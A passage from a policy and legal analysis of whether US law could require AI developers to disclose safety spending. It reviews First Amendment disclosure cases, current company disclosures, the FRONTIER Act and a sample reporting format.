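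A court would probably apply *Zauderer* if a state ordered a glassworks to publish how many tonnes of dust left its chimney, but it would apply strict scrutiny if the state ordered the company to say whether the jobs it provided justified the dust.

### Meat, minerals and share buybacks

For years, it was unclear whether *Zauderer* covered only disclosures that correct a misleading advertisement. In *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), the full federal appeals court in Washington decided that it also covers disclosures that serve other purposes. The Department of Agriculture required meat labels to name the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Nobody claimed the old labels were deceptive, but the court upheld the rule because many shoppers want to know where their meat comes from and the information could help them during an outbreak of food poisoning.

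The same court was much less receptive to the SEC's conflict minerals rule, which required some companies to say, both in a report to the SEC and on their own websites, that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a three-judge panel struck down this requirement in April 2014. It reconsidered the case after the meat ruling and reached the same result in August 2015, by two votes to one.

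The majority gave two main reasons. It read *Zauderer* as covering advertisements and point-of-sale labels, not reports to the SEC, and it thought the phrase was controversial because it made a company accept moral responsibility for a war. The SEC replied that Congress had defined "conflict free", so the phrase only stated a fact about the company's minerals. The majority answered that, by this reasoning, a government could define "environmentally sustainable" and then force companies to say that their products weren't. The rest of the reporting requirement stayed in force because the manufacturers had not challenged it on free-speech grounds.

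In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 against a California law on pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion. Licensed centres had to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the centre's own and concerned a highly controversial subject. It added that California could have run its own advertising campaign. Unlicensed centres had to disclose that they had no licence, a fact about themselves. They won too, because California had shown only a hypothetical harm and required the notice in as many as 13 languages. Even a factual disclosure requirement can therefore fail if the government can't explain why it is needed or makes it too burdensome.

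The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was more willing to allow mandated financial reports in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023). The SEC had required companies to publish their reasons for buying back their own shares. The court applied *Zauderer* and rejected the free-speech claim, holding that a company's reasons for its own purchases were factual and uncontroversial. But the challengers won on a procedural claim because the SEC had not properly answered their comments or analysed the rule's costs and benefits. The SEC missed a 30-day deadline to fix this, and the court threw out the rule in December 2023. The rule's failure is therefore not evidence that the Constitution forbids requiring companies to give their reasons.

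### Reports to state officials

The California law at issue in the Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) required large social media platforms to report to the state attorney general twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to say whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and drug distribution, and how many posts they had flagged in each category. A company that left out or misstated something material risked penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

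The trial judge had applied *Zauderer*, reasoning that a company only had to describe policies it already had, and that a report on a controversial subject isn't itself controversial. The appeals court held instead that the reports were not commercial speech and that requiring them likely failed strict scrutiny. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasoning that a company's view of what counts as hate speech is protected opinion, and that writing this view into a policy does not turn it into commercial speech. The court also objected that a company had to "recast its content-moderation practices in language prescribed by the State" (quoted by the think tank AEI). It did not decide whether California could require platforms to file their terms of service and describe how they enforce them if the law dropped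 the list of categories.

The closest precedent for a safety spending mandate is an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report on any drug that costs at least $100 a month and whose price has risen by 10 percent or more in a year. The report must include the drug's sales revenue and profit, the factors behind the price rise, and the direct costs of making, marketing and distributing it. It must also give the direct cost of "ongoing safety and effectiveness research". The drug makers' trade association challenged the law and lost in the Ninth Circuit in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). The court held that economic information about particular drugs on the market is commercial speech and that the law passed the intermediate test, so it did not need to decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

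The ruling is only somewhat encouraging for anyone drafting an AI mandate. The association made free-speech arguments only against the duty to explain price rises, so the judges did not hear a specific attack on the research figure. Judge Carlos Bea, who dissented in part, accepted the duties to report prices, sales revenue and time on the market, but costs were not among the items he accepted.

The Oregon regulator also keeps much of the information it receives from the public, because it withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. By May 2020 companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports. The regulator has never published anything that a company claimed as a trade secret. AI developers could well claim that their safety budgets are trade secrets too.

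### The rulings of 2026

On 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's two climate disclosure laws in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million to report on their climate-related financial risks. The judges split 2 to 1 and considered only which claims were likely to succeed, so the case continues.

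The majority treated three kinds of disclosure differently:

- Emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys (Scopes 1 and 2) are facts about the company that matter to investors. The majority called this commercial speech and let the requirement stand under the intermediate test.
- Emissions by suppliers, customers and others in the value chain (Scope 3) are too remote from the company's own business to count as commercial speech. Companies would often have to estimate them from industry averages, and the requirement likely fails strict scrutiny.
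- Climate risk reports call for predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and for judgements about how climate change should affect a company's strategy. These likely fail strict scrutiny too.

For Scopes 1 and 2, the Ninth Circuit accepted California's interests in informing investors and cutting emissions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). It rejected a third interest, preventing misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled anyone. On cutting emissions, the majority credited studies that found reductions of about 7 to 8 percent under mandatory reporting, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The majority also rejected the argument that California should have covered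 only public companies, which matters for a law meant to cover private AI developers.

Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked SB 253 entirely. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* reports his view that company-wide emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful. The business groups had until 23 November to ask for a rehearing, and the Supreme Court could also take the case. The trial court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3, and the law includes a clause meant to ensure that it can.

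xAI's case is the only one of these about AI. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data on twelve topics, such as its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while xAI's lawsuit continues. He reasoned that the summaries help people choose between models, which likely makes them commercial speech, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026).

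xAI also argued that the law would expose its trade secrets and take its property without compensation. Bernal found its claims about trade secrets too general, because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries, as Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him on 18 November. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no decision as of 28 November.

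### Four possible duties for AI developers

No court appears to have ruled on a duty to report AI safety spending, so the forecasts below are analysis based on these cases, not settled law.

| Duty | What a developer might have to write | Closest cases | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dollar figure | "We spent $300 million on the activities listed in Schedule A." | Oregon drug costs; Scopes 1 and 2 | Probably survives |
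| A ratio labelled "safety" | "Our safety ratio was 3 percent." | Scopes 1 and 2; conflict minerals | Uncertain |
| An explanation of why the figure is adequate | "This is adequate because..." | Share buybacks; SB 261 | Probably fails in the Ninth Circuit |
| An admission that it is not adequate | "We do not spend enough on safety." | Conflict minerals | Almost certainly fails |

A developer that reports a dollar figure under a statutory definition describes its own past conduct and does not have to give an opinion. The definition should cover only recognisable activities, such as testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. If it included work on hate speech or disinformation, a developer that regards such work as censorship could argue that California was repeating the mistake it made with X. The mandate should also exclude spending by suppliers and customers, because including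 it would resemble Scope 3 emissions reporting.

The dollar figure's link to a transaction is still a weak point. Oregon's reports concern particular drugs that people can buy, but a developer's safety budget may include research on models it never releases. Reporting a figure for each released model would be closer to the Oregon law, but the developer would have to divide the cost of shared research among models.

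California's emissions law covers whole companies, but the majority upheld it partly because high emissions may be a sign of lower returns for investors. A low safety budget is a less clear sign, since shareholders may gain from the savings and would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe. Bernal's reasoning about customers who compare models may therefore be a better defence of mandated safety-spending disclosure than investors' interests.

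The government would also need evidence that publishing the figure does some good. If its stated goal were to inform customers, it could show that business customers ask about safety before they choose a model. If the goal were to reduce harm, it would have no studies of AI like the ones on emissions. Injuries fell after mining companies had to publish their violations, which is some support, but those companies were not reporting spending.

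Converting the dollar figure to a ratio is only arithmetic, but calling it a "safety ratio" adds a judgement, because a reader may conclude that a developer with a ratio of 3 percent neglects safety. Anthropic says that safety work is spread across its teams, so it could object to publishing a number that implies otherwise. The court in the conflict minerals case did not think a statutory definition solved this problem, although the dissenting judge saw the required phrase as factual, with a defined meaning. A drafter can largely avoid the dispute with a more neutral name, such as "Schedule A spending as a share of research and development". Letting developers add a comment would be fair, but the majority in that case did not think a chance to explain was enough to make a compelled label constitutional.

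Lawyers would disagree most about the explanation. The Fifth Circuit let the SEC ask for reasons for share buybacks, and the Ninth Circuit let Oregon ask for the factors behind a price rise. Both duties concerned decisions that companies had already made. Judging whether $300 million is adequate requires a view of how dangerous future models will be, which is closer to the predictions SB 261 required. A legally safer rule would require companies to disclose which factors the board considered when it set the budget, and whether it approved less than the safety team requested.

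Sending the explanation to a regulator in confidence would help, because it reduces the risk to trade secrets and doesn't put the government's words in front of customers, but it would not remove the constitutional problem. X's reports went to the attorney general, and the court still applied strict scrutiny. In another 2024 case, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit kept California from making online businesses assess how their products might harm children, even though the state would have kept those reports confidential. A state AI law modeled on New York's requirement that boards confirm they have allocated sufficient resources to cybersecurity could face a similar challenge.

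A requirement that a developer say it spends too little on safety would be the hardest disclosure duty to defend, because researchers disagree about how much safety work is enough. Such disagreement can defeat a mandate. In *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped California from requiring a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, whose risks scientists disputed.

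The answer also depends on which court hears the case. The Fifth Circuit applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to a securities disclosure, the D.C. Circuit confined that test to advertising and labels, and the Ninth Circuit has avoided deciding whether *Zauderer* applies by using the intermediate test. Judges also disagree about whether a plain fact counts as controversial because its subject is controversial. An Oregon trial judge thought drug prices were too controversial for *Zauderer*, and AI safety may well become so too.

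A legislature can require the spending figure and any explanation of it in separate provisions, and state that if a court strikes down one, the other remains in force. It can also let a regulator judge whether the spending is adequate, since the First Amendment doesn't prevent an agency from collecting the figures and publishing its own opinion that a developer's budget is too small.

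## Applying these designs to AI developers

A regulator that wanted to publish an opinion on a developer's safety budget today would have very little information to base it on. No enacted law appears to require a frontier developer to report what it spends on safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but not a budget. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, criticises the evidence on how far AI has automated AI research for depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Evidence on safety spending also depends almost entirely on such releases.

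### What developers disclose now

OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute no staff numbers. When asked about its plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, it cited an initial $25 billion commitment by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which promised in March 2026 to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. The $25 billion is for both curing disease and "AI resilience", and OpenAI did not say in its answer how much would go to each. The money is also the Foundation's, so the figure does not show what OpenAI spends on making its own models safe.

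Outsiders have tried to fill the gap by examining developers' publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort titles into safety and other work. It warns against reading much into the difference between Google DeepMind and its two main rivals, because listing a paper in an index is not the same as putting a post on a company's front page.

The most useful figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which includes a breakdown of the company's computing. In the week of 13 to 20 July, 6 percent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). For research that AI agents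 carried out, the share was 12 percent. Anthropic calls the figures conservative because, as the Reuters reporter Soni explains in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, it counted computing as capability work when it served safety and capability equally.

Anthropic also cautions that some safety research relies more on people than on computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If so, safety's share of staff should be higher than its share of computing. Yet Glass.ai counted only 119 safety employees, about 2 percent of Anthropic's staff in September, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts at roughly 5,300. The two shares aren't really comparable, because the 5,300 include salespeople and lawyers, while the 6 percent leaves out the computing that serves customers. Anthropic also disputes the 119. Still,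 a critic could cite a source for 2 percent, and an admirer could cite one for 12.

Some readers misread the figures within a day. The Bloomberg reporter Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went toward safety monitoring. The percentages were shares of only its research computing, and Anthropic had counted much more than monitoring as safety.

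In its draft prospectus, Anthropic gave no figure for safety research but warned that such research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The public version of 26 October reports $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to the newspaper's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

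Even with that total, a reader can't convert the 6 percent into dollars. It would be about $540 million if all that computing had gone to research, but about $180 million if only a third had. One week in July may also have been unusual. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filing remains confidential and that the company said going public "may be a while".

OpenAI made a much more specific promise in July 2023, when it said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems smarter than people, over the next four years. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised computing power.

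The promise also covered only a fixed amount of computing, 20 percent of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so if OpenAI's total grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2 percent. OpenAI did not commit to publishing how much the team received, so outsiders learned about the shortfall from the press.

### A law that measures only the total

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed in July, uses AI development spending to decide which developers it covers. A developer must have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and must pass two financial tests over the preceding 36 months:

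| Category | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus an assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

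The spending test covers amounts "attributable to artificial intelligence development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", whether the company treats them as an expense or as an asset. This avoids the mismatch between American and international R&D totals.

The definition covers "attributable" costs but has no rule for dividing a cost shared between activities. A developer that buys a $6 billion data centre and uses it half the time to train models and half the time to serve customers might count $6 billion or $3 billion. The total also depends on when costs are incurred. A developer that buys the data centre incurs the cost more or less at once, while one that rents the same capacity for $1.2 billion a year incurs only $3.6 billion in 36 months.

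These problems are fairly minor for a threshold, because only developers close to it need an exact figure. A developer that spent about $30 billion over the period is very large whether the exact figure is $28 billion or $32 billion. But a spending ratio needs a reliable denominator from every developer. If Congress passed the bill, regulators would probably have to decide what counts toward the total, and a later law on safety spending could use their definition.

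The definition counts security and evaluation in the same total as everything else, so the total alone does not show how much went to safety. A developer just below a threshold could also cross it by testing its models more. This probably wouldn't deter much testing, since companies would rarely be that close to the threshold.

### One budget, four ratios

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion in a year on R&D and related work, including:

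- $200 million on dedicated safety research;
- $300 million on testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards;
- $1.5 billion on training that makes its models both safer and more useful;
- $400 million on security, which keeps thieves from stealing the models.

The other $7.6 billion has no safety purpose. The developer could report any of four ratios, each derived from a rule in an existing regime.

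| What counts as safety | Amount | Ratio | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated research | $200 million | 2 percent | The OECD's definition of R&D, applied to safety |
| Research, testing and monitoring | $500 million | 5 percent | The 1992 fallback in the PACE survey |
| Everything on the list | $2.4 billion | 24 percent | The SEC's weather note |
| Everything, but only a fifth of the joint training | $1.2 billion | 12 percent | PACE's main method |

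The OECD's criteria give a ratio of 2 percent because they exclude most routine testing and monitoring. The PACE fallback depends on a project's main purpose, so it gives 5 percent if the developer says it trains its models mainly to please customers and secures them mainly to protect its business. The ratio rises to 9 percent if the developer says instead that it secures them mainly to keep dangerous models away from criminals.

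By the SEC's test, safety was presumably a "significant contributing factor" in all four items, so all $2.4 billion counts.

For PACE's main method, the developer estimates that it would have spent $1.2 billion on training anyway to produce a model that customers would buy. The remaining $300 million, a fifth of the total, is the extra cost, which makes the ratio 12 percent. If the developer had put the extra cost at a tenth, the ratio would be 10.5 percent, and at half it would be 16.5 percent. The developer should also estimate the extra cost of security, since any company with valuable files would protect them. If only $100 million of the $400 million spent on security was extra, the ratio would fall from 12 percent to 9 percent.

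A developer that wanted to look careful would report 24 percent, and a rival with the same budget but more cautious lawyers might report 2 percent, without either of them lying. The mandate therefore has to set the rule for counting safety spending, and preferably also require developers to publish the underlying amounts so that readers can apply a different rule.

### A minimal report

The report below would cover every developer above a size threshold, whether or not it is publicly traded. The figures continue the example, and last year's figures are also invented.

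| Category | This year | Last year, restated | Share of development computing | Conduct record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated safety research | $200 million | $150 million | 2 percent | 12 projects begun, 9 finished, 2 cancelled |
| Testing and monitoring | $300 million | $250 million | 3 percent | 4 models released, one before all planned tests were complete |
| Joint training | $1.5 billion | $1.0 billion | 20 percent | Methods used, and the baseline for any estimate of extra cost |
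| Security | $400 million | $300 million | Under 1 percent | 3 serious intrusions |
| All development spending | $10 billion | $7 billion | 100 percent | One release delayed six weeks to fix a fault |

The developer reports each spending category on a separate line. It does not add the lines together or label any of them a "safety ratio", which reduces the risk of a free-speech challenge. Readers can see that it spent a third more on safety research than last year, but that this spending fell from 2.1 to 2 percent of the total.

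**A stated rule for joint work.** The full $1.5 billion appears on its own line and nowhere else. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for regular reports on computing, which would count any work that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.

Their rule makes sense for verifying that companies are slowing down, where the dangerous mistake is to miss capabilities research. In a report on safety spending, the same rule would make a developer that builds safety into its main training look negligent. A separate line for joint work avoids that without letting the developer claim the whole amount as safety spending.

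Spending disclosures would be more informative if they covered computing as well as money. Dollar figures alone can mislead, because a developer that owns its chips may pay much less for an hour of computing than one that rents them. Computing figures alone leave out researchers' salaries. Staff numbers will probably become less informative as AI does more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the share of AI R&D spending that goes to capital, partly to see whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

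Percentages of computing also depend on the denominator and on which activities count. In an example from Dean and Larsen, R&D that does not advance capabilities uses 4 percent of all computing, or about 6 percent of R&D computing. Including the filters that screen for misuse raises the share of all computing to 8 percent. Companies also use different chips, so Dean and Larsen want them to convert their computing figures to a common unit and publish the conversion rates.

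Suppose a developer reported spending $200 million on testing and monitoring last year. This year it reports $300 million, an apparent increase of 50 percent, but it now counts the staff who review suspicious conversations under monitoring instead of customer support. Restating last year's figure to include them gives $250 million, so spending on the same activities rose by 20 percent.

An accountant can check the payments, but an independent reviewer with technical knowledge has to check how they are categorised. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies describe, say, 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random but with more weight on those that use more computing. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like its safety share. That would be a good start, although a company can end a voluntary arrangement more easily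 than one required by law.

Anthropic said in its prospectus that it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. The spending lines would not show the cost of such a delay. If the FRONTIER Act passed, its annual audits could supply part of a record of the developer's conduct. These audits would be weaker than a government inspection of a mine because the developer would choose and pay the auditor, though neither could have a financial interest in the other.

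### Cost

Dean and Larsen's system would require companies to log every use of their computing, including who ran it, on which chips and with what data, and possibly to publish results every two weeks. A safety report could be much less demanding. After the year ends, the regulator could choose four weeks at random and require the developer to classify only the computing from those weeks. The developer would still have to keep logs all year, and the sample might miss a short, expensive project, but the report would rest on four times as much evidence as Anthropic's did.

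A safety report that cost $1 million, about what the SEC expected its climate rule to cost a large registrant in the first year, would take up 0.01 percent of the example developer's budget. It would take up 0.3 percent for a developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold, which averages $333 million a year. Nobody has tried an AI report on this scale, so it might cost several times more, but companies of this size could still afford it. Extending the requirement to small developers would be harder to justify.

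### Secrecy

Developers have a stronger case when they object that disclosure would help their competitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid accelerating other developers. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the danger.

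McCandlish's argument is reasonable for research methods but hardly applies to four annual totals. Knowing that Anthropic spent $300 million on testing would not show a rival how to train a better model. Anthropic has also already voluntarily published the share of its computing that goes to safety, so it can't think such a figure is very dangerous to disclose.

Descriptions of individual projects could reveal more, so the developer could show those only to the checker. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a useful model. METR could not publish the redacted material, but it had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. The law should also state that the totals are public. Otherwise developers could claim them as trade secrets, as drug makers have done thousands of times in Oregon.

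### False precision

The same budget can yield a safety share anywhere from 2 to 24 percent, which is a good argument against reporting a single ratio and against basing a legal minimum on one. It is a less persuasive argument against reporting separate lines, because spending on dedicated research is about as certain as most figures in a company's internal accounts. For joint training, the developer could give a range for the extra cost, such as $150 million to $750 million, instead of exactly $300 million.

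Journalists would still add up the spending lines and rank the companies. Those rankings would be unreliable, but readers could use the restated figures to compare each developer's spending with its own spending the year before.

### Relabelling

If a low figure is embarrassing, managers have an incentive to label ordinary work as safety research. Two of the loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen are capabilities research misclassified as safety research and computing that a company uses elsewhere and leaves out of its report. They think either could happen without anyone deliberately lying. To discourage this, they would require companies to state explicitly that they are not using these loopholes. They would eventually move the reports to financial filings or another channel with real liability, where the risk of penalties for a false statement would give executives a reason to check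 it first.

Dean and Larsen argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had a strong incentive to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm the slowdown in their example, in which capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of computing. But if the error were 6 percent of all computing, it would exceed the total that many developers are likely to use for safety research. An audit designed to verify a slowdown could therefore fail to detect that a developer had made up most of the safety work it reported.

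The random sample of projects and the conduct record would help the checker detect relabelling. If reported safety research doubled while the number of projects and researchers stayed the same, the checker would have reason to look for relabelled projects. A developer could still relabel a few projects each year, and restating only one earlier year's figures would hide most of the cumulative change. In 1975 the SEC's staff wanted five years of environmental spending figures, and restating five years of safety spending would make gradual relabelling much easier to spot.
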